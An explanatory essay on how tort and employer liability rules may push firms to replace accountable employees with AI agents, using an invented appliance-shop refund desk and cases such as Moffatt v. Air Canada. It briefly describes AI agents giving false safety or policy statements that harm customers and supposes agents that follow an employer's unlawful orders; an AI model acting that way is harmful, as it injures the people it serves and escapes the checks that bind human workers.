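# AI agents, employer liability and the incentive to replace accountable people

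## What an employer pays for when an employee causes harm

Employers pay for much of the harm their employees do to others at work. Someone hit by a careless delivery driver can claim compensation from the driver's employer, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Courts developed this liability for human workers as part of tort law, the part of civil law that makes people compensate those they wrong. Firms can now give some of the same work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction at each step. An AI agent is not an employee, so the switch may change who pays when a task goes wrong. If victims bear more of the cost as a result, a firm may prefer the AI agent for that reason alone, even where a person would do the job more safely.

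An online shop that sells household appliances can have either a clerk or an AI agent handle refund requests. Suppose a customer writes that her heater smells of burning and asks for her money back. The clerk or agent refuses and tells her that the smell is normal. That night the heater catches fire, burns her and damages the flat next door. If the refusal was wrong, the shop owes her the price of the heater under its contract of sale, regardless of who refused. The burns and the damage to the neighbour's flat fall under tort law, where what the shop owes may depend on whether a clerk or an AI agent wrote the reply.

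In the AI version of the story, the shop is the deployer, the firm that puts an AI agent to work and is therefore in the employer's position. The software company that built the refund agent is the developer. The clerk's version comes first because nobody can tell whether the AI agent is cheaper without knowing what the shop pays for the clerk.

### The grounds of liability

*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies four forms of liability that AI systems are likely to trigger in the United States. All four predate AI, and the heater example can illustrate most of them.

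Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A clerk who calls a heater safe without checking the list of recalled products is negligent if a reasonable clerk would have checked.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took reasonable care. It applies to a few unusually dangerous activities, so a demolition firm that uses explosives pays for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it laid the charges carefully.

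Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. If bad wiring in a heater starts a fire, for example, the heater's manufacturer is liable. Lawyers usually class this as strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. But Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that courts judging a product's design often compare it with alternatives, which comes close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care.

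Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. American lawyers call it respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". A shop, for example, pays for a clerk's bad advice even if it trained the clerk properly and checked a sample of the clerk's replies.

Vicarious liability looks like strict liability from the employer's side, but it requires a wrong by the employee. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, a UK Supreme Court judgment, Burrows (2023) explains that a vicariously liable employer has broken no duty of its own; the employee owed the duty and broke it. Under strict liability, the demolition firm pays even if nobody was at fault. The shop is vicariously liable only if the clerk did something wrongful, so it is not vicariously liable if the clerk checked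 the list, found nothing and gave sensible advice.

### From the clerk's mistake to the shop's bill

A victim who sues the shop must therefore show that the clerk committed a wrong, that the clerk was an employee, and that the wrong fell within what American courts call the "scope of employment" and English courts call the "course of employment."

The scope of employment covers more than what the employer permitted. Burrows recounts an old English test that includes an unauthorised way of doing an authorised job. A clerk who is told to check the recall list but skips it to get through the queue is still answering refund requests for the shop. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, quotes the argument that a company liable only for what it had authorised could order all its staff to be careful and then escape liability whenever they were careless.

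An employer is not liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing business of their own. The traditional phrase for this is a "frolic of his own", which the barristers' chambers 5RB uses in its summary of a 2020 British case about the supermarket chain Morrisons. An internal auditor had the job of passing payroll data to the company's outside auditors. He did so, but he also put the data on a public website and sent it to newspapers, in revenge for an earlier disciplinary case. His colleagues sued the company and lost. He had the data because of his job, but the Supreme Court held that the disclosure, part of a vendetta against his employer, was not closely enough connected with the work he was authorised to do.

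In most American courts, an employer's vicarious liability depends on the employee's motive. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, employers are not vicariously liable for what employees do separately from their work and with no aim of helping the employer. An employer is therefore not liable when a refund clerk copies customers' card numbers to go shopping, and usually not when an employee commits a sexual assault. Geistfeld opens with a 2023 Utah case in which a patient with chronic pain alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication. The employer was not vicariously liable, even though the job had given him that power over her.

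Courts in California take a broader view. In one case, a building worker threw a hammer at a man after an argument on site, and the employer had to pay because the quarrel arose out of the work. The courts reason that such injuries are a foreseeable cost of doing business. Most other American courts have declined to follow, and Geistfeld thinks they are at least partly right, because if being a cost of business were enough, firms would have to pay for every injury they cause, careless or not. He proposes a narrower rule, under which an employer would be liable for an employee's private misconduct if the job had foreseeably raised the risk of it above the level found outside work. That rule would probably cover the Utah patient, but the motive test remains the law in most states. Victims therefore already bear some of the losses that employees cause, and a fair comparison with AI agents has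 to start from that fact.

The exception for independent contractors further limits what an employer pays for. A firm that buys a service from someone running a separate business is not normally liable for that person's torts. Barclays Bank sent job applicants, many of them teenagers, to a doctor for medical examinations, and a number of them later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank had arranged the appointments and supplied the report form, but the doctor worked from his own house, took a fee for each report and had plenty of other work. In 2020 the Supreme Court therefore treated him as an independent contractor and held that the bank was not vicariously liable. Similarly, if the appliance shop passed its refunds to an outside call centre, the call centre would be liable for its clerks' torts and the shop generally would not.

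Courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by whether the hiring firm could direct how the work was done, even if it wasn't supervising at the moment of the accident. American courts also weigh who supplied the tools, how long the arrangement lasted, whether payment was by the hour or by the job, and whether the work was part of the firm's regular business. A firm can be liable even for harm caused by a contractor in some cases, such as when the work is inherently dangerous or the law forbids the firm to delegate the duty.

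Whether a company is liable for harm can depend on whether the person who caused it was an employee or an independent contractor. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984), which much of the later economic work builds on, describes a case at a petrol station. The oil company Cities Service owned the station, the land and the main equipment, and leased them to an operator who was the eleventh in under seven years. The operator poured petrol into a hot carburettor, the can caught fire, and he threw it onto the plaintiff, who was severely burned. He had hardly any insurance and no assets to pay with, and he filed for bankruptcy about eight months later. The company had once cut his rent to a dollar a month, and it later guaranteed his earnings for three months, which looks much like a wage. A federal appeals court nonetheless held in 1965 that he was an independent contractor, because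 he ran the station from day to day and chose his own hours and staff, so Cities Service paid nothing.

Sykes suspects that such arrangements survive partly because an operator who cannot pay damages is useful to the oil company. The contract terms are consistent with this, but the company may simply have wanted an outlet for its petrol in a poor location. His criticism of the legal test is better supported. If courts consider how much control the contract provides for, rather than how much the firm could exercise, a firm can escape liability by agreeing not to exercise any.

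An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness. Negligent hiring means taking someone on without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to train or watch them properly. These claims can succeed where vicarious liability fails. If the shop hired a clerk with a known record of identity theft and gave him access to card numbers, his thefts would be a frolic, so the shop would not be vicariously liable, but it could be liable for having put him there. The victim must prove what the shop did wrong as well as what the clerk did. But if the employer was flagrantly careless, an American court may add punitive damages, which Geistfeld says vicarious liability alone does not justify.

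### Why the employer pays

The simplest justification for employer liability is fairness. The core idea for Burrows appears to be that whoever benefits from a person's work should bear the cost of the wrongs that person commits in doing it. Economists give a different reason, which is more useful here because it predicts what would happen without the rule.

Most employees are judgment-proof, meaning they are too poor to pay the damages a court could award. Suppose that a refund clerk's work carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a mistake that ends in a $500,000 judgment, and that the clerk could pay $20,000 before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $500 a year. If the clerk alone were liable, the clerk's expected payment would be $20, and the people harmed would bear the other $480. Sykes describes that $480 as extra expected profit for the employer and employee together, which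 they can divide through the wage.

Checking every complaint against the recall list takes $100 worth of working time a year and halves the risk. The check prevents $250 of expected harm, so it is worth doing, but it saves the clerk only $10. A shop that has to pay the whole judgment saves the full $250, so it has a reason to insist on the check. It also faces the full cost of the work, including the expected harm, when it decides how much of the work to do.

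Employer liability matters because clerks cannot pay the judgments against them and employment contracts seldom address liability. Sykes finds that if clerks could pay any judgment in full, and could divide liability with the shop by contract at no cost, it would matter very little which of them the law held liable, because they would agree on the same division either way.

Making the employer pay achieves more because employers can reduce the risk. They choose their staff, train them, and can watch them or at least inspect samples of their work. They can also impose penalties that a court can't. Bankruptcy usually wipes out a clerk's debts and protects his later wages from the victim, but his employer can still refuse him a rise, demote him or dismiss him. According to *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, this works only if the job is worth more to the employee than the next one he could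 get. That is usually true for an experienced engineer, but it may not be for a refund clerk in a town full of call centres.

Later work adds to the list of things employers can do. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of the field, notes that an outsider may be unable to tell which of a firm's employees made the mistake, while the firm can often find out. If it can't, it can still change the training or reorganise the work. *Beyond master-servant* (2005) goes further, arguing that organisations influence their employees' torts because they ultimately determine whether employees try to take worthwhile precautions. In the heater case, the shop decides whether the recall list appears on the clerk's screen and how many complaints the clerk has to close in an hour.

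The economists raised most of the objections themselves. Moving liability away from employees who could have paid may make them less careful if the employer cannot see how carefully they work and finds it too expensive to reward them for avoiding accidents. Kraakman also reports an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that a firm that investigates its own staff produces evidence against itself, and so may investigate less than it should. Arlen was writing about crimes, but the same incentive exists in civil cases where outsiders would struggle to detect the wrong. For example, the shop holds the refund records and gains by not handing them over, since its vicarious liability depends on proof of the clerk's negligence.

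All of this is theory, since neither the 1984 article nor the 1998 survey measures whether vicarious liability reduces accidents. The size of the effect must also vary by trade. But the prediction that liability reduces harm seems right for a refund desk, where the clerk has little money and the employer can easily read a written record of every reply.

### What the clerk has at stake

Vicarious liability makes the employer liable without releasing the employee. The victim may sue either or both, but cannot collect more than her total loss. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that under American law, a person who acts for someone else remains personally liable for their own negligence or fraud, even when doing exactly the job they were given.

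An employee who causes harm can be sued, but they may also be dismissed, and future employers may hear about it. A professional body can strike off a pharmacist or an accountant, who then loses the right to practise anywhere. Serious wrongdoing can lead to prison. A refund clerk has no licence to lose, so how much personal accountability a firm gives up by replacing an employee with an AI agent depends heavily on the job.

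An employee can also resist a harmful order. Suppose the shop's manager learns that the heaters are dangerous and tells the clerks to reject every complaint about them to avoid a costly recall. A clerk can refuse. Under the American rules that Cheong and colleagues summarise, a person acting for another has to follow only lawful instructions, and should tell the other person when declining one. The clerk can also report the order to a regulator, or describe it under oath if the customer sues. Even a clerk who isn't especially brave has a selfish reason to object if the clerk could personally end up in court.

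*Law-Following AI (2025)* argues that this check could disappear when AI agents replace people. People obey the law partly from fear of the consequences and partly from respect for it, and an AI agent built only to serve its user would have no such respect. The article is mainly concerned with governments and with AI agents more capable than those of its day. Its argument also depends on how the agent is designed, because a developer can build one to refuse unlawful orders. But the threat of liability still could not deter the agent itself because, as Cheong and colleagues point out, it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Any deterrence has to work on the companies behind it.

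In practice, few victims pursue an employee when a solvent employer is available. Kraakman says that where the damages are large, the firm ends up paying, and the employee at most loses the job and some limited assets. An employer that has paid normally has a legal right to recover the money from the employee. Sykes reports that employers very rarely use it, although the studies he cites date from 1948 and 1954. Suing a clerk costs more than it brings in. Many employers even agree to cover any damages awarded against their staff, which makes commercial sense because a firm can insure a whole workforce more cheaply than each worker could insure alone. A clerk may also find it hard to refuse an unlawful order, since the manager who gave it may decide whether the clerk keeps the job.

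That leaves dismissal as the main penalty for most employees, with professional discipline or prosecution for some. Dismissal may be too mild where the possible harm is very large. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1993 that courts should sometimes fine or imprison employees even when the firm pays full compensation, because losing a job and a few savings cannot match the damage a careless person can do. They accepted that this would raise wages, since people expect higher pay for taking personal risks at work. The firm therefore bears part of the employee's risk through its payroll. A firm that uses an AI agent pays no such premium for risk to the agent itself.

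## Calculating how liability affects the choice between a person and an AI agent

Saving on wages is an ordinary reason to automate a refund desk. Whether the law also favours the AI agent depends on how much of the agent's lower cost comes from harm that the shop stops paying for and other people bear.

### Care level and activity level

Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that liability rules affect both how carefully people carry out an activity (the care level) and how much of it they do (the activity level). For a driver, speed is a matter of care and mileage is a matter of activity. In his simplest model, only the injurer can prevent accidents, the victims are strangers to the injurer, lawsuits cost nothing, and courts can see exactly how careful the injurer was.

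The recall check at the refund desk illustrates the result. Suppose the shop's owner answers safety complaints herself, with no employee involved. Checking each complaint against the list of recalled products costs her $100 a year and cuts the expected harm to others from $500 to $250. Under strict liability she pays for all the harm, so her total cost is $350 with the check and $500 without it. Under negligence she pays for the harm only if she skips the check, so her total cost is $100 with it and $500 without it. Checking costs her less under either rule, so she does it.

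The owner pays for the remaining $250 of expected harm under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. If answering complaints earns her $200 a year in repeat business, she will keep doing it under negligence, because it costs her only $100. Under strict liability she would stop, because she would pay the full cost of $350, which includes the remaining harm.

Shavell (2005) sets this out in symbols in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be the spending on care each time someone carries out the activity, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm it causes, z the number of repetitions and b(z) the benefit to the injurer. Social welfare is b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), and an injurer under strict liability maximises the same quantity. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the proper care, x\*, never pays damages and so maximises b(z) − zx\*. This leaves out zp(x\*)h, the expected harm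 that remains after due care, which grows with every repetition. The injurer therefore continues until one more repetition is worth only x\*, although each repetition should be worth at least x\* + p(x\*)h.

For businesses, the effect works through prices. In Shavell's 1980 example, careful taxi drivers who do not pay for the injuries they cause charge fares that are too low. People then take too many taxis, and the taxis hit more pedestrians.

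Strict liability works less well when victims can also affect the risk. Pedestrians who receive full compensation whenever they cross carefully have no financial reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and on each side's care can give both sides the right incentives, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is the better rule where limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's.

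Customers who know how risky a shop's advice is will treat the risk as part of the price, so a shop that gives dangerous advice loses business even if it never pays damages. This does not protect a customer who cannot tell how reliable the refund desk is, or the neighbour whose flat burns.

### Why choosing a machine is partly an activity-level choice

Courts could treat too much activity as negligence, but they rarely do. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* notes that courts examine a driver's speed but do not ask whether the mileage was worth the risk, though it disputes that this always results in too much activity. Shavell thought courts rarely consider activity levels because judges would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and they seldom know enough to do so.

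He also pointed out that the same problem affects any decision that courts leave out of the due care standard, such as how much a firm spends on research into safer technology. If courts do not consider that spending when they decide whether the firm was negligent, the firm will probably spend too little.

The choice between a person and a machine is often another such decision. If an AI refund agent wrongly tells a customer that her heater is safe, a court applying negligence would ask whether the shop had tested the agent, given it the recall list and checked a sample of its replies. The court would be less likely to ask whether the shop should have kept its clerks. A shop that meets the standard of care for running the agent could then use it for every complaint without paying for the harm it still causes.

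The choice is only partly a matter of activity level, because a court can also treat a bad choice of agent as careless. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a rule for AI agents similar to the American rule on negligent hiring and supervision. A shop might then be liable for using a system to handle safety complaints when it knew the system could not recognise an emergency. The rule would not help people harmed by an AI agent that the shop had good reason to choose and supervised properly.

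Courts could also demand extra care to make up for their inability to control how much of an activity takes place. Shavell found that this usually makes the best standard of care under negligence stricter, partly because the added expense discourages the activity. For an AI agent, that might mean more testing than the direct safety benefit would justify. Victims would still bear any harm that the extra testing did not prevent.

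Strict liability would cover that harm, but courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and answering refund requests is neither. Shavell (2018) criticises this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

Employer liability falls between the two rules. The shop takes its clerks' negligent slips into account when it decides how much work to give the clerks, and victims bear the losses only from accidents that are nobody's fault. With an AI agent there is no negligent employee, so victims may also bear the losses from mistakes that would have counted as negligent if a clerk had made them.

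### The liability advantage

A firm choosing between a person and an AI agent compares the operating cost of each plus the harm it would pay for. The comparison that matters for society is operating cost plus all the harm. Operating cost appears in both, so the two comparisons differ only by the unpaid harm, which is the expected harm a firm causes to others and does not pay for. The liability advantage is the difference between the unpaid harm of the two options:

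Liability advantage = unpaid harm of using the AI agent − unpaid harm of using a person

Both figures must cover the same work. A rare loss enters as its size multiplied by its probability.

In this invented example, an appliance shop's refund desk handles 100,000 requests a year. Using people costs $500,000 and causes $60,000 of expected harm. Of that harm, $40,000 comes from negligent slips, which the shop pays for as the employer, and $20,000 comes from accidents that nobody pays for.

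An AI agent that does the same work costs $440,000, including the staff who oversee it, and causes $150,000 of expected harm. Of that, $30,000 comes from the shop's own negligence, such as forgetting to update the recall list, and the shop pays for it. The other $120,000 comes from a 1% chance each year of a $12 million loss that nobody can prove was the shop's fault.

Such a loss could arise from what Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, call a design limitation, where a robot behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw, although its design is not legally defective. Their example is a self-driving car that cannot know that a particular stretch of road is unusually slippery. At the refund desk, the AI agent might treat a new battery fault as harmless because of the words customers use to describe it. A clerk might make the same mistake a few times before a colleague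 noticed, but the AI agent could repeat it with hundreds of customers.

| Yearly figures (invented) | Person | AI agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operating cost | $500,000 | $440,000 |
| Harm the shop pays for | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| **Cost to the shop** | **$540,000** | **$470,000** |
| Unpaid harm | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| **Cost to society** | **$560,000** | **$590,000** |

The shop saves $70,000 a year by choosing the AI agent, and society loses $30,000. The liability advantage is $120,000 minus $20,000, or $100,000, which equals the shop's saving plus society's loss.

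With the harm figures unchanged, the liability advantage leads the shop to the wrong choice only if the AI agent costs between $410,000 and $510,000 to operate. The shop prefers the agent if it costs less than $510,000, but society is better off with it only if it costs less than $410,000. At $400,000, switching to the agent would benefit society by $10,000 a year, though the shop would still have little financial reason to prevent the $12 million loss.

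If the AI agent left only $20,000 unpaid, the same amount as a person, the shop would choose correctly between them. It might still do slightly too much refund work with either one.

Making liability stricter only for work done by people could worsen the distortion. If the shop also had to pay for accidents in which no clerk was at fault, the cost of using people would rise to $560,000 and the AI agent's liability advantage to $120,000. *Second Best Damage Action Deterrence* (2006) warns that, in tort law generally, stricter liability for one activity can have bad results when people can switch to a substitute that the law reaches less effectively.

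The example assumes that the developer does not pay for the $12 million loss either. If the developer did pay, and raised its fee to cover the expected cost, the shop would be paying for that harm through the fee. The fee increase should then count only as paid harm, because counting it as operating cost too would include the same money twice.

### How cheap extra runs add to the harm

The table compares two ways of handling the same 100,000 requests. But a shop that has an AI agent may find new work for it, because each additional run costs so little.

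On the figures above, the AI agent causes $1.50 of expected harm per request, of which the shop pays 30 cents and other people bear $1.20. If the computing for one more run costs 10 cents, that run costs the shop 40 cents in total and society $1.60.

The shop decides to let customers ask the AI agent whether their old appliances are still safe to use. Each answer brings in 50 cents of extra profit on sales. Clerks cost $5 per request before counting any harm, so the shop would not have paid them to do this. With the AI agent, it earns 10 cents per answer. If customers ask 400,000 questions a year, the shop gains $40,000, while the expected harm borne by other people rises by $480,000, from $120,000 to $600,000.

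This calculation, like Shavell's model, treats the harm per run as constant. The actual harm per run could be lower if most of the new questions are harmless, or higher if they concern more dangerous products than the refund requests did. Either way, comparing the AI agent with the clerks it replaced would leave out the added harm, because the clerks never handled these questions.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) studies a similar incentive in a model where firms also decide how much to spend on checking their AI agents' work. A firm's expected liability depends on the number of agents, the share of their work that nobody verifies, how far the agents depart from what people intended, and the price the firm pays for the resulting harm. Running more agents gives the firm more reason to check them, but only if that price is above zero. As the price approaches zero,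 the firm cuts its checks to the minimum and deploys agents it has not verified. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on how firms behave.

Catalini and colleagues include damage to reputation and insurance requirements in the price, along with legal penalties. An estimate for a real firm should include them too. If the shop expected the risk of a large fire to cost it $25,000 a year in lost business, its incentive to choose the AI agent would be $25,000 smaller. It would still choose the AI agent, which would cost $495,000, compared with $540,000 for the person.

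### Robots with two modes

Shavell's analysis of businesses assumes a competitive market, but the developer of an AI agent may have few competitors. The developer also decides how much to spend on making the agent more autonomous. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024), a working paper from the French research centre EconomiX, includes both features in its model.

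A single manufacturer sells robots that can run autonomously or under human control. Circumstances such as the weather determine which mode is suitable, and the manufacturer's research makes the autonomous mode more likely to be suitable. In autonomous mode, the manufacturer can prevent accidents through maintenance, such as software updates, and faces product liability. Under human control, the user can prevent accidents by taking care, and is subject to ordinary tort law. The victims are outsiders who cannot protect themselves. Courts know which mode was in use, set the standard of care correctly and award full compensation.

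Each of the two areas of law can use negligence or strict liability, giving four combinations. Langlais and Li find that manufacturers and users take the right amount of care under all four, for the same reason as in Shavell's model, but that the number of robots sold and the amount of research are generally wrong. For a given amount of research, the manufacturer sells the most robots when both areas use negligence and the fewest when both use strict liability, because strict liability raises the manufacturer's costs and reduces what users are willing to pay. If only product liability moves from strict liability to negligence, both sales and research increase. Changing the rule for users can raise or lower them, depending on how large the market already is.

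Selling more robots can be good or bad for society. A monopolist tends to sell too few because it keeps its price above its costs, and making it pay for every accident can reduce sales further. A negligence rule increases sales, but possibly by too much. Langlais and Li identify one arrangement that produces both the right amount of research and the right number of robots. It requires strict liability in both areas, a regulator that sets that number, and a manufacturer that can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. In the published version, *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (2025), they conclude that strict liability throughout never dominates the other combinations.

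These results matter for the refund desk because a developer's profit margin can partly offset the liability advantage. Suppose $50,000 of the AI agent's $440,000 operating cost is monopoly profit. That money moves from the shop to the developer without using up any resources, so the AI agent's cost to society is $540,000, less than the $560,000 cost of using people. The shop is then right to choose the AI agent, even though the liability advantage is still $100,000. If the law made the shop pay for all the harm without reducing the developer's margin, the AI agent would cost the shop $590,000, and the shop would wrongly keep the clerks.

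Langlais and Li assume that preventing accidents is cheaper in the autonomous mode, and therefore that this mode has lower accident costs overall. Their model cannot show whether an AI agent is safer than a person. They also give no numerical estimates of how large these effects would be in a real market.

### Savings from not employing people

A firm that uses an AI agent also avoids employment costs such as payroll taxes, sick pay and the expense of dismissing staff. These belong in operating cost. They can also distort the choice, but changing liability for harm to outsiders would be the wrong way to correct that distortion.

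Suppose that $50,000 of the $500,000 cost of using people is payroll tax, and that the developer earns no monopoly profit. The tax is a cost to the shop but not to society, because the government receives the money. Using people would then cost society $510,000, and switching to the AI agent would make society $80,000 worse off instead of $30,000. The total distortion would be $150,000, of which $100,000 would still come from the liability advantage.

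Some liability savings do not distort the choice between a person and an AI agent. An AI agent cannot hurt its back lifting boxes, so a warehouse that replaces workers with AI agents may save on injury costs because fewer injuries occur.

Firms may have other reasons to automate too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a market in which each firm that automates erodes the revenue that all firms depend on, so a step that is profitable for one firm can leave all of them worse off. The paper also cites a finding that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invest in AI automation rather than in other information technology. A firm that automates to escape such scrutiny may do so regardless of who is liable for harm to its customers.

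### Common errors in the estimate

An AI agent with a lower error rate than the clerks can still cause more harm. Suppose the clerks make 2,000 mistakes in their 100,000 requests and each mistake causes an average of $30 of harm. The total is the $60,000 in the table. If the AI agent makes only 500 mistakes but each causes an average of $300 of harm, the total is $150,000, two and a half times as much.

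A short trial would probably not reveal the difference. In 99 years out of 100, the $12 million loss does not occur, and the AI agent causes about $30,000 of harm, compared with about $60,000 for the clerks. Even a ten-year trial would have about a 90% chance of not including the large loss.

Records of human mistakes may not help much either. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) predicts that autonomous systems will dramatically reduce the number and severity of accidents, but that the accidents they still cause will differ from those a careful driver cannot avoid. For example, a machine may miss a freak event that any person would have noticed.

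The AI agent is not necessarily more dangerous than the people it would replace. Guerra and colleagues expected machine errors to cost society far less than human negligence, and thought that encouraging the switch to robots would probably reduce accident costs dramatically even without better liability rules. They were writing about robots in general, so their prediction is weak evidence about a refund agent. If the chance of the $12 million loss were 0.1% instead of 1%, the AI agent would cause only $42,000 of expected harm and leave $12,000 of it unpaid. Its cost to society would be $482,000, well below the $560,000 for people, and its liability advantage would be minus $8,000.

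An AI agent can also be safer than people and still have a liability advantage. If the chance of the large loss were one in 500, the AI agent would cause $54,000 of expected harm, less than the clerks' $60,000, but $24,000 of its harm would go unpaid, compared with $20,000 of theirs. In this example, the AI agent has a liability advantage whenever the chance is above one in 600 (about 0.17%). It remains the better choice for society until the chance reaches 0.75%.

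Between those two points, a rule that simply discouraged firms from using AI agents would make society worse off. A rule that made someone pay for the harm would still let a firm choose the AI agent when it was worth its full cost. *Liability for robots II*, by Guerra, Parisi and Pi, proposes one such rule, under which manufacturers would pay for accidents when nobody was negligent. One shop would need centuries of records to distinguish a chance of one in 600 from one of 0.75%, so an estimate would have to combine records from many firms or come from deliberate testing.

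## Checking what a firm pays for when its AI agent causes harm

In the refund desk example, the shop pays for only $30,000 of the $150,000 of harm that its AI agent causes each year. How realistic that is depends on the kind of harm. Civil law requires different proof from a customer who relied on a false promise, a neighbour whose flat burned and a job applicant whom a screening program rejected because of her age. Some of their claims are about as easy to win against a firm that used an AI agent as against one that used a person, but others are much harder.

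### Why an AI agent cannot be negligent

Under vicarious liability, courts impute a shop clerk's negligence to the employer, which has to pay for it. An AI agent has no negligence to impute, because only a person or an organisation can owe a legal duty. Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their actions to their owners.

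A court can attribute an AI agent's action to a firm without finding the firm at fault. If the agent tells the customer that the smell is normal, a court can treat the message as the shop's own, but the shop is negligent only if it was careless itself, perhaps by choosing an unsuitable agent or giving it an old recall list. In *Liability for AI Agents*, a study of American tort law, Herbosch (2025) finds that deployers face only negligence liability and calls discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents "misplaced". Other scholars, such as Mihailis Diamantis, have proposed treating algorithms much like employees.

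The victim of an AI agent's mistake must therefore usually prove that the deployer was at fault, or sue the developer and prove that the agent was a defective product. The difference between liability for employees and for AI agents is smaller in some countries. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer can avoid tort liability for an employee's act by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, so German employers pay for fewer of their employees' mistakes.

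None of this matters for claims that do not depend on fault, and contract claims are the main example.

### Broken promises and false statements

Suppose a shop's refund desk promises a customer her money back and the shop then refuses to pay. If a clerk made the promise, the customer must show that the clerk had the authority to make it, or that the shop made it look that way. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. The same goes for an AI agent that the shop has put on its website to handle refunds. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a customer can form a contract by dealing with a firm's automated system.

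It is harder for a customer to recover money over a false statement that is not a promise, because the usual claim is negligent misrepresentation. She must show that the statement was false, that the speaker was careless in making it, and that she lost money by reasonably relying on it. If the speaker was a clerk, the clerk's own carelessness meets the second requirement.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how such a claim can work when a chatbot made the statement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, recounts the facts. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal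 entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, rather than holding it vicariously liable for the chatbot. But it had little evidence about how the chatbot worked, so it in effect inferred the airline's carelessness from the wrong answer. If a court reasons this way, a customer misled by a chatbot can prove a claim almost as easily as one misled by a clerk. Other courts may reason differently, because a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind them. A deployer with good testing records would also have a better defence than Air Canada offered.

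A German case is closer to the refund desk, because the firm, a cosmetic clinic, had bought its chatbot from a contractor. The chatbot answered questions on the website of the clinic, which was run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 it wrongly stated that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered to book an appointment. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under unfair competition law, won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026, and later published the judgment.

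The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell why it had given those answers. It also claimed that the contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own material, which contained no false information about the doctors. The court still held the clinic responsible. After the complaint, the clinic had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, and the judges took this as proof that the clinic controlled what the chatbot told customers. They compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a user's answers, which an earlier ruling had treated as a tool of the company behind it.

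DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), reads the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. But the Hamm court ordered the clinic only to stop making the statements and pay €260 towards the association's costs. German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. A patient who wanted compensation would have to bring a different claim. The clinic may still appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

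### Injuries and damaged property

The customer whose heater caught fire and her neighbour both need compensation. If a clerk told her that the smell was normal, then to recover from the shop they must prove that the clerk was careless, that the reply was part of the clerk's job, and that a careful reply would have prevented the fire. In many American states they could also sue the shop for selling a defective heater, but that claim is the same whether a clerk or an AI agent answered the complaint.

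If a shop's AI agent sends a reply that causes harm, the person harmed must show what the shop did wrong. Herbosch says the two likely grounds are that the shop chose an agent clearly unsuited to the job or supervised it too little. He notes that American law imposes a general duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and that using AI does not raise the standard.

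Courts can use a test named after the American judge Learned Hand to decide how much supervision is reasonable. Under this test, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. This condition is written B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of the loss and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose that having a person read every complaint about smoke or burning costs the shop $20,000 a year and reduces the chance of the $12 million loss from 2% to 1%. This precaution prevents $120,000 of expected harm a year, so skipping it would be negligent. Having a person read every other safety question as well would cost another $40,000 and reduce the chance to 0.8%, preventing only $24,000 of expected harm, so the shop can reasonably decide against it. The remaining 1% chance amounts to $120,000 of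 expected harm a year, which the victims bear.

Firms that deploy AI agents therefore gain most when they have been careful themselves, because that care can excuse them from paying for an agent's mistake but not for a clerk's.

Causation is also harder to prove when the mistake was made by an AI agent rather than a clerk. If a clerk didn't check the recall list and the heater was on it, the customer can easily show what a careful clerk would have told her. If the shop tested its AI agent too little, she must show that more testing would probably have prevented this particular answer, which is hard because even a well-tested agent gives some wrong answers. If she argues that the shop should not have used an AI agent at all, the shop can reply that a clerk might have made the same mistake.

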